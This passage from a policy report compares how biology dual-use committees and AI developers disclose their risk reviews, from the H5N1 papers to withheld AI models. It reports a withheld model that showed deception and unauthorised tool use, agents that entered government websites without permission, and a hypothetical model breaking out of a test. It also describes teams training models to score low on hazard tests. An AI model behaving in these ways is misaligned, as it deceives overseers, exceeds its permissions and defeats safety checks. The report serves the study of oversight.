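Facebook then set up its own review process. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described it in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. Managers with relevant expertise screen proposals and send the more sensitive ones to a group that includes specialists in law, ethics and policy. The reviewers consider the research's benefits and possible harms, whether it is consistent with what users expect, and how well it protects their information.

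Outsiders could now criticise the procedure, for example by objecting that a company can easily persuade itself that users expect whatever it plans to do. But Facebook did not publish the group's decisions, so outsiders could not check whether the group had ever turned down a study like the one in 2012.

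## Publishing dangerous research: lessons from dual-use biology committees

If scientists learn how a virus could become more contagious, publishing the details might help health officials watch for the same change in nature, or help someone cause it on purpose. Explaining why a paper is dangerous can also be dangerous, so committees that review dual use research of concern (DURC) have to consider how much of their own reasoning to reveal, as well as the risks of the paper itself.

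### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper about H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

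The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the main findings without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It feared harm on the scale of a pandemic and did not think the benefits of full publication justified that risk. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would still get them. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers back while the argument continued.

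This was a plan for tiered disclosure, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details or for stopping recipients from passing them on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could build one quickly, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. It was also late to start keeping the work secret, since Fouchier had described it at a conference the previous September.

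In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions and some new data had persuaded the majority that the papers would not immediately help anyone do harm. Fouchier had explained, for example, that ferrets infected through the air did not die of the virus. The majority also gave more weight to the benefits, because countries could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. Both papers came out in full by the end of June.

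The board met in private, partly because it discussed unpublished methods and classified information. The public still learned how it had voted and why the majority had changed its mind. But a serious complaint about the March meeting became public only because someone leaked a letter. In it, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, told the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that he believed officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication.

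Publishing the list of speakers would not have helped anyone make a virus, and it would have let outsiders check part of Osterholm's complaint. Larch could similarly publish its reviewers' votes and the names of the experts they heard from, without revealing how testers got past the biology filter.

### How a dual-use committee works

The teams had already done the bird flu experiments by the time the board saw their papers. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013. That February, the government published draft rules that would make research institutions look for dual-use projects much earlier.

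The final version was the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014). It applied to institutions that received federal money for life-science research and worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, even if somebody else was paying for the project. Suppose a university microbiologist wanted to study how plague bacteria become resistant to a drug. The review would go like this:

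1. The microbiologist refers the project to the university's review committee, because plague is on the list. The referral includes the microbiologist's own view on whether the work could have any of seven listed effects, such as drug resistance or easier spread.
2. The committee checks that view. If it finds that none of the seven effects applies, the review ends, although the microbiologist must come back if the work changes.
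3. If an effect does apply, the committee assesses the risk and decides whether the project meets the definition of DURC. It has 30 days to tell the agency funding the project, whichever way it decides.
4. For a DURC project, the committee also considers the benefits and has 90 days to submit a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan covers how the scientists will carry out the research and how they will communicate it.
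5. The funding agency approves the plan, normally within 60 days. The work should not go ahead without an approved plan, and the committee reviews the plan at least once a year.

The committee needed at least five members, and anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it could not take part in the review. The university could set up a new committee, use an existing one or hire a commercial one. It also had to give scientists a way to appeal a finding that their work was dual-use research of concern (DURC). Unlike Larch, whose chief executive can overrule its reviewers, a university could not approve its own plan.

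NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a list of questions and answers, explained that a DURC finding alone was no reason to stop a project or keep its results secret.

Institutions had to provide information about their review process to anyone who asked, but they did not have to publish their decisions, risk assessments, plans or minutes. The draft was slightly more open. According to *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), a notice from the White House science office (OSTP), it would have made committees keep their procedures accessible to the public, but without posting minutes or the details of particular cases. The government had therefore considered much the same choice that AI developers face, and it decided to require disclosure of procedures on request but not of outcomes.

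Published procedures are useful up to a point. Virginia Tech's policy, for example, sets out when a scientist must refer a project and which body reviews it, so an outsider can see that the process depends on scientists recognising that their own work might be dangerous. Some commenters on the draft objected that this judgement was subjective and that scientists might lack the expertise to make it. Two institutions with experience of such reviews replied that involving the scientists improved the reviews.

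Other comments warned that institutions might reach very different decisions. British researchers had measured that problem in ethics committees by comparing their minutes, but nobody outside government could measure it in DURC committees from their procedures alone.

### Public rules and private decisions

In 2017 the US health department (HHS) adopted a separate framework, usually called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), for the riskiest proposals. It covered work with pathogens that scientists had made more contagious or deadly and that might cause a pandemic. An agency considering funding such a project referred it to a group within the department, which weighed the risks and benefits and advised on whether to go ahead.

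HHS published the framework, including the criteria for approval, but did not name the reviewers or release their reasons. The public had some say in the rules themselves. Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate that American oversight of this research developed through two decades of advisory reports, public comment periods and revisions.

In 2019, journalists reported that HHS had approved new funding for the two bird flu teams without announcing it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, objected in the *Washington Post*. They argued that an accident could harm people around the world, so officials should explain publicly why they thought the benefits were worth the risk. The department said it kept the reviews private because they contained confidential information from grant applications.

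That is a fair reason to redact parts of a review, but not to withhold all of it. A grant application does not include the reviewers' names or a statement that they expected the project to improve vaccines, which other scientists could dispute if it were published. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that HHS share non-sensitive information about these reviews with researchers, Congress and the public.

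The White House issued a new policy in 2024 that combined the DURC and P3CO rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and found it much clearer than the old guidance. But he was disappointed that the public would still get no detailed information about the projects under review.

People who would have had to apply the policy were less sure it was clear. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Participants complained of undefined terms and expected two institutions to interpret the same rules differently. They asked for practical examples, which past decisions could have supplied.

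The 2024 policy was never properly tested. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### What the minutes of biosafety committees revealed

Institutional biosafety committees, a related group, provide better evidence about disclosure. Since 1976, American institutions that receive NIH money have needed one to review work that alters DNA. These committees deal mainly with accidents, while DURC committees deal with misuse, though one committee can do both jobs. NIH's guidelines have long required biosafety committees to give their minutes to anyone who asks.

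In January 2004, Edward Hammond asked. Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, and faxed nearly 400 committees to request the minutes of their last two meetings. Field, in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, reported the results in 2005:

| Type of institution | Replied | Sent minutes that included reviews of research |
|---|---|---|
| Public universities | 82% | About 67% |
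| Private universities | 79% | 57% |
| Biotechnology companies | 45% | Not reported |

Some committees had few or no minutes to send the Sunshine Project. Tulane University, which was building three more high-security laboratories, had none because its committee had worked by telephone and email until 2004. Rockefeller University's committee had reviewed 161 projects in four and a half years but could produce only one set of minutes. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted to writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

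Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that Hammond set out to learn about weapons research but instead found that some committees barely functioned.

Hammond's Sunshine Project rated fewer than 5% of 439 committees as adequate on public oversight, according to *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* in The UCSD Guardian. That rating reflects a campaigner's standards, and a committee that ignored a stranger's fax may still have reviewed its research carefully. NIH officials thought that many universities had simply misunderstood ambiguous guidelines. But surveys by other researchers in 2002, 2007 and 2010 also found widespread failures. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure that the relevant experiments were reviewed.

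The requests changed some committees' behaviour. NIH sent out new guidance on minutes in 2004, and the committees at Tulane and Rockefeller then began meeting in person. Emory University's full committee, which had not been reviewing projects, began voting on them. By the time of Field's article, NIH was investigating Hammond's complaints but had not penalised any university.

### An accident that was not in the minutes

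The Sunshine Project's best-known discovery also exposed a weakness of minutes. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught the bacterium *Brucella* in a laboratory and fell seriously ill. University officials did not tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates such laboratories, for about a year. CDC inspectors visited in 2006 while an employee was home sick but did not find out about the illness, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

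The Sunshine Project published reports on this infection and on a separate incident that exposed other workers to Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's research on these agents in July 2007. As Katsnelson reported in *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, the university later agreed to pay $1 million for more than a dozen safety violations.

In *Texas A&M Conceals Another Biowarfare Accident*, the Sunshine Project complained that the committee's minutes never mentioned the Q fever accident and that the university had released only a few emails about either incident. The group could recognize the omission only because it already knew about the accident, and the minutes alone would not have alerted anyone. Larch's minutes could be just as misleading if staff never told the reviewers that a model had broken out of a test.

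Even so, a tiny group with a right to request records found what federal inspectors had missed. The inspectors had legal powers but relied on the university to report infections. AI regulators who receive only company-written summaries are in a similar position.

### From minutes on request to minutes online

The right to request minutes is less useful if institutions can ignore the request. In October 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent committee minutes and a chance to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually provided both, a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months, and one never replied. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit the committees, because it did not see that as a funder's job.

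Some of the institutions' reluctance was understandable. Researchers feared harassment, particularly after virologists received threats during the Covid-19 pandemic, and minutes could reveal where a laboratory kept dangerous pathogens. Boston University was posting all its minutes anyway. It had promised full openness after residents objected to a laboratory that would study Ebola and similar diseases. The city also had to approve the riskiest work, which sometimes slowed research. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw compliance at the university, did not think the local rules necessarily made anyone safer.

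NIH no longer relies on requests. For meetings from 1 June 2025 onwards, institutions must post the minutes online as soon as the committee approves them. CITI Program's *The NIH Mandate for Posting IBC Minutes*, an interview with Regina Allen, director of Virginia Tech's biosafety committee programme, explains the rules. Institutions can redact trade secrets, students' names, personal details and the exact location of dangerous agents, but not the name of the scientist in charge of a project. They must keep the minutes online for five years.

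Allen remembered some panic when NIH announced the rule, then a realisation that the panic was unnecessary. The practical problems were mostly small. For instance, NIH did not define "immediately", and Allen needed a colleague to publish her edits to the committee's web page, so she settled on 24 hours.

The posted minutes already let outsiders check some of what Hammond had to request by fax. Texas A&M University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) for June record that the meeting was open to the public, 14 voting members attended and a community member was absent. Texas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes Transparency* page lists one meeting as cancelled, so readers won't think its minutes are missing.

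Delays are still possible, because a committee has to post its minutes only after approving them. When the CDC's own biosafety committee met in December 2025, the minutes of a September meeting were still awaiting approval (CDC, 2026). A committee that meets every three months can therefore comply fully and still not post its minutes until about three months after the meeting.

Hundreds of institutions that work with altered organisms now have to publish the records of their hazard reviews. This weakens the claim that publishing them is impractical, though it doesn't show that laboratories have become safer. An AI developer could follow the same rule by publishing the minutes by default and redacting a short list of things, such as working methods for getting past a filter.

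### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, resulted from Trump's order of May 2025 and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It no longer uses the list of 15 agents and can apply to any biological agent.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only has the potential to lead to such work may still receive funding after a national review body examines it. The body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the funding agency decides.

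This system is stronger in one respect than the one it replaces. Scientists still make the first judgement about their own projects, but they must now put it in writing. Each year the review body can audit up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared harmless, so it may catch a danger that a scientist has overlooked or hidden. Institutions and scientists that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

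The government presents the policy as a gain for openness as well. ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency within HHS, promises a "public-facing independent third-party review body". Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a statement by the director of NIH, describes it as fulfilling a pledge of strong and transparent oversight. The policy's actual terms are more mixed:

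| | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| An institution's review procedure | Available to the public on request | No duty to disclose |
| Verdicts | No duty to publish | The national body reports publicly once a year on its recommendations |
| Reviewers' names | No duty to publish | The national body must provide its members' names, but the policy does not specify to whom |
| Minutes and reasons | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

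The yearly report improves on P3CO, under which the public learned of approvals from journalists. It must leave out anything that might compromise security, business secrets or personal information. But the policy does not specify whether the report should describe each project, give reasons or just count the approvals and refusals. A scientist could also be months into an experiment before the public learns that the review body recommended it.

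Calling the body an "independent third party" is also generous. Federal funding agencies set it up, and its members are officials and subject-matter experts. They must have no conflicts of interest, and they are independent of the university that wants to do the research, whereas Larch's five reviewers are not independent of Larch. The federal body's members are less clearly independent of the government, which decides whether to fund the research.

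Scientists have complained mainly about what the policy bans. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the categories are so broad that stopping the work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

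The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025, before the policy was issued, would stay suspended for the time being. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and critics doubt that this work poses the kind of danger the policy is meant to prevent. In the article, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, accuses the government of wanting to discourage all research on infectious diseases. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that flagged projects can move forward once the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The policy's deadlines for these steps fell in October and November.

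Better disclosure would answer some of these complaints. A tuberculosis researcher cannot tell from the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" whether an experiment is allowed, and a wrong guess could cost five years of funding. The review body could publish a paragraph of reasons for each decision, without the methods. Unlike a yearly count of approvals, this would let the researcher see how it had treated similar work and let critics on the other side see whether it was approving dangerous projects.

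The policy largely excludes the work AI developers do. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that can design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns. It applies once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. A university that wanted to build a pathogen designed with Larch 3 might need the national body's review, but Larch could release the model without one.

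## Withholding a model or paper while publishing its review

Suppose Larch finishes a later model, Larch 5, and decides that it is too dangerous to release. Outsiders can't use or test the model, so they have to judge the decision from whatever Larch publishes. Larch could compromise by withholding the model and publishing its review. The first advice on the H5N1 papers, to print the findings without the methods, was a similar compromise.

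### The case for the exchange

The danger lies mostly in the model or paper itself, not in the review. Someone could use Larch 5's stolen weights to plan an attack, but couldn't plan one from the fact that the model scored 91% on the automated test or that all five reviewers opposed releasing it. Larch can therefore publish most of its review at little risk, and the public can hold it to account by checking whether it follows its rules even when they require it to withhold a product.

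The main weakness of the exchange is that nobody outside Larch can repeat the tests. Users will probably find out if a company releases a model it wrongly declared safe, but the mistake of withholding a safe model may never be discovered, because the evidence stays on the company's computers.

A company may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. The claim is easier to believe when the company is giving something up, as it would be if Larch 5 were ready to sell and customers were waiting. If the model was too slow and costly to sell anyway, the company would lose nothing by withholding it and would get free publicity.

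### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried a form of this exchange in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a research paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, with about 124 million weights. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, and the training data and code. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

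OpenAI's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, listed these dangers but did not report any test of how much the model would help with them. Critics could read the model's scores on ordinary language tests and try the small version, but they could not tell from either whether the large one was dangerous. Some researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear to attract attention while making its work impossible to reproduce.

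OpenAI released the middle two versions in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study the risks. Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

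The exchange worked fairly well in the end because it was temporary. With each release, outsiders could check what OpenAI had claimed about that version, and the students' copy gave them a second way to study the risk. Outsiders would have neither check on Larch 5 if Larch never released it and nobody else could afford to build a copy.

### Conjecture's policy on hazardous information

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, also tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019 but decided not to release the result after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, which published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture was mainly worried about ideas that would help other people build more powerful AI sooner.

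Conjecture published its policy on sharing information but withheld the ideas the policy protected. Under the policy, staff may share secret information only with particular individuals, private information only within a particular group, and public information with anyone.

Other companies could copy the rules, and critics could object to them, for example because Conjecture judged for itself which of its ideas were dangerous. But outsiders couldn't tell from the policy how often Conjecture kept an idea secret or whether the secret ideas were any good. Any company with such a policy could blame secrecy for a thin research record, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

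A secret idea is harder to review in public than a secret model. Larch can publish Larch 5's scores without giving anyone the model, but a one-sentence description of a new training method might be enough for a competitor to copy it. The company could still publish, each year, how many projects were at each level and how many it had moved from secret to public. Readers would then at least know whether the rules ever led the company to release an idea.

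### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026) revealed in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, shortly before a planned October launch.

In a fairly general statement reported by the Associated Press in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff more about the deception and overstepping in an interview. For example, the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

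The interview suggests OpenAI was willing to discuss the decision, which it may have planned to announce anyway. But an interview is a poor substitute for a published review, and readers still did not know how OpenAI had measured either problem.

The announcement seems unlikely to have been mainly advertising, because OpenAI lost a launch and admitted that its newest model was less honest than the one before. But OpenAI had a reason to look careful that week. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

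OpenAI could have let outsiders check part of its claim, because they already had access to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared that model's resistance to jailbreaks with that of an earlier release, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could likewise have published a deception test and the scores of both Astra models. Outsiders could then have run the test on GPT-6 Astra. A matching score would have shown that OpenAI ran and scored the test as it described, though it would not have proved the score for GPT-6.1 Astra.

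### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay disclosing several delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

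Even reporters confused these decisions. Johnson opens by describing a six-week delay to a model's release, combining the release pause with the training delay. Nolan (2026) describes a delay to training under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A short public notice for each decision, naming the model and the activity affected, would have prevented this.

Readers also had little to check. Amodei said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, but in the passage Johnson quotes, he doesn't give the standard or the classifiers' results, or name the delayed models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the classifiers missed dangerous requests.

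Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence about the company's motives, because Amodei announced other things in the same essay and share prices move for many reasons. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's earlier call for an industry-wide slowdown, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

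In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly wants companies to benefit from caution. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and favourable press, so competitors copy them. If this works, a company gains from appearing cautious whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Outsiders need to see the review to tell whether it was.

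Critics could still dispute Amodei's strategy without seeing Anthropic's test results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied the next day that making the risks very small would probably require an international agreement and many years of slowdown. But critics would have needed the results to argue that the classifiers were already good enough, or much worse than Amodei implied.

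Anthropic had given outsiders more to examine with an earlier model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it judged Mythos 5, a version without safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release, but it released a version with safeguards, called Fable. Outsiders could attack Fable's safeguards, and anyone who got past them would learn something about what the withheld version could do.

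### Two sets of cryptographic discoveries

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which uses hard problems about grid-like mathematical structures to protect data from future quantum computers. It did not release the Claude models that had produced the results. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication. On publication day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, released its own assessment.

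The main paper describes an attack that needs surprisingly little extra computation as designers increase *n*, the size of one part of the encryption. As a simplified example, an attack that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2^256 steps when *n* is 256 and 2^512 when *n* is 512, while an attack that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps needs only 2^64 and 2^81. The real attack grows in the second way, but other factors mean it needs enormously more computation than this example at the sizes people use.

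CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the two American standards that use such lattices. Previously known attacks would take vastly fewer operations, and those are also impractical. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and add security in another way, so the slow growth doesn't directly apply to them. However, the panel expected people to improve the attack.

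Publishing the papers helped to correct an exaggerated story. Otto describes a weekend of online speculation that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption. The day after publication, Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, that the new algorithms did not break lattice-based cryptography. Cryptographers could work this out without access to Claude, because anyone with the right training can check a mathematical argument regardless of its source. Checking a claim that a model is deceptive, however, requires access to the model.

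Some of Anthropic's findings were harder to check, such as its report to the panel that it had found no better attacks on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers. As with a pass on a safety test, the value of that result depends on how thorough the search was. If a system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a thorough search would find the flaw 80% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 17%. If a careless search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

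Details of other discoveries stayed secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption already in use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and that the agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels.

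In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly" told the government and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

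This secrecy is easier to defend than OpenAI's silence about its deception scores. An attacker who knew the method might use it before banks and governments had replaced their encryption, whereas a deception score would be of little use to them. Outsiders also have some reason to believe the claim, because two competitors reported similar findings and British officials backed them up. Anthropic and OpenAI also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, when they had previously expected to do it several years from now. The change is expensive, and outsiders can partly check it because anyone can see which encryption methods a public website accepts.

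Readers cannot check the word "promptly" without the dates. The companies may have good reasons to withhold them for now, because the dates could help others work out which models made the discoveries and how long they took. Once most systems have changed over, those reasons will be much weaker, and the companies could publish the dates along with the methods.

### When the weights are open

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders get the model but may not get the review. If Larch released the weights of Larch 3, an independent biologist could ask it new questions, train it to stop refusing and see how much help it gave. The biologist would not have to trust Larch's figure of 74%. These tests would be better evidence of what the model can do than any system card.

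But a biologist who found that the model was dangerous could not tell from the weights whether Larch had missed the danger or had seen it and released the model anyway. The vote, the objection about three days of testing and the chief executive's decision would remain private. People need to know these things to predict how Larch will treat its next model. The discovery would also come too late to undo the release, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep them.

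DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its models' weights but received one of the Future of Life Institute's F grades for risk assessment. Outsiders could examine its models as closely as they liked and still know very little about how the company had decided to release them.

OpenAI published both the weights and a review when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, its staff trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, because attackers with the weights could do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the trained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold in both areas. Other researchers could repeat this training on the public weights, although it would take expertise and a lot of computing power.

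### What a review of a withheld model should contain

If Larch wants people to believe that Larch 5 is too dangerous to release, it has to give them something to check besides its word. Its review could include the following:

| What to publish | What Larch might write | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact decision | "No customers will get Larch 5. Forty staff may use it for security research." | Tell a withheld model from a delayed one, and see who still uses it |
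| The rule and its date | "We set this threshold in March and tested the model in September." | See whether Larch changed the rule to suit the model |
| Scores beside those of a released model | "Larch 5 scored 91%. Larch 3 scored 74%." | Repeat the Larch 3 half of the comparison |
| Tests that found nothing | "Two testers spent 300 hours looking for ways to steal passwords and found none." | Judge how much the negative result is worth |
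| Doubts and costs | "One reviewer thought a filter would be enough. We had expected to launch in November." | Judge whether the decision was a close one and whether it cost Larch anything |
| Outside testers | The testers' names, who paid them and how long they had the model | Ask someone other than Larch |
| The next decision | "We will review this again in June." | Ask Larch in June what it decided |

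The comparison with a released model matters most because it is the only row with work that outsiders can repeat. Larch would have to publish some test questions, but it could use a harmless set of similar difficulty to the dangerous ones and report both models' scores on it. The row on outside testers matters more when Larch has no comparable model on the market, because confidential access for evaluators may then be the only independent check.

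Larch should also list each omission and the reason for it. For the most sensitive parts, it could leave a dated copy of the full review with an independent organisation and commit to publishing it once the danger has passed. Readers could then compare the two versions and see whether Larch had rewritten its reasons.

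## Whether published tests get gamed

When a developer publishes its test questions, outsiders can check whether the test is any good, but everyone also learns what it leaves out. The developer can then game the test by working only on what it measures. This is a good reason to keep some parts of a procedure secret, but companies sometimes use it to justify withholding parts that nobody could game.

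### Who could exploit a published test

Larch's own staff have the most to gain from gaming the test. A score above 70% on the 200 biology questions means a slow, expensive study and perhaps a delayed launch. If the team training Larch 4 knows the questions, it can train the model to do badly on them while leaving most of its dangerous knowledge intact. The model would then score below 70% and still help a novice who asked something slightly different. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that checks its progress against the same questions every week will tend to keep whatever changes lower the score.

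People who want to misuse a model could also use detailed test questions to infer what the developer may have missed. Knowing who signs off on a release would help them very little.

A model can also benefit from a published test without anyone intending it. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers. The model can then repeat an answer from memory instead of working it out, a problem that researchers call contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a developer's ordinary training measurements cannot reveal this, since a memorised answer raises the score just as a real improvement would. To detect contamination, the developer needs questions that it has withheld or that are newer than its training data. A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test, a risk that *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026)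 describes.

### When secrecy works

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compared exams to speed traps. If police announce which roads they are watching, drivers slow down on those roads and speed on the others. If police keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on the fine.

Suppose a regulator has time to test Larch 4 for only 20 of 100 possible hazards. Each hazard costs Larch 1 to fix, and Larch pays a penalty for each test it fails. If the list of the 20 hazards is public and the penalty is more than 1, Larch fixes those 20 and ignores the other 80.

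If the items are secret, each hazard has a 20% chance of being on the test. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for leaving a hazard alone is 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is more than the cost of fixing it, so Larch fixes all 100. With a penalty of 4, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the cost of fixing it, so Larch fixes none.

| Penalty per failed item | Average cost of ignoring a hazard when items are secret | Hazards Larch fixes if items are secret | Hazards Larch fixes if items are public |
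|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore helps only when the penalty is above 5. A longer test lowers that threshold, so if the regulator could test for 50 of the hazards, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough. By the same logic, Lazear advises teachers to announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult, because those students might otherwise not study at all.

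The example is simplified, since Larch doesn't have a complete list of its model's hazards and one fix may deal with several of them. If the 20 public items are the most dangerous ones, ignoring the rest may also matter less than one would expect from the numbers.

It is unclear which row of the table AI developers belong in. California's SB 53 does not fine a company for failing a hazard test. The main penalty for a bad result is a delayed launch or a costly safeguard, and the company usually decides whether to impose it. A developer that expects to waive the penalty has little reason to fix anything, whether or not the test is secret.

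### Secret stress tests for banks

The US Federal Reserve has had to choose whether to publish how its stress tests for large banks work or only the results. Each year it uses 21 linked models to estimate how much the banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) each bank must have.

For years the Fed published only a broad description of its stress-test models. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that in 2019 the Fed began to give more information about some equations and key variables, and to show how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. It still did not reveal the models in full.

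Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed whether a regulator should reveal its stress test models to banks. A bank that knows the models can game them, for instance by buying assets whose risks the models underestimate. But a bank that doesn't know them may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test.

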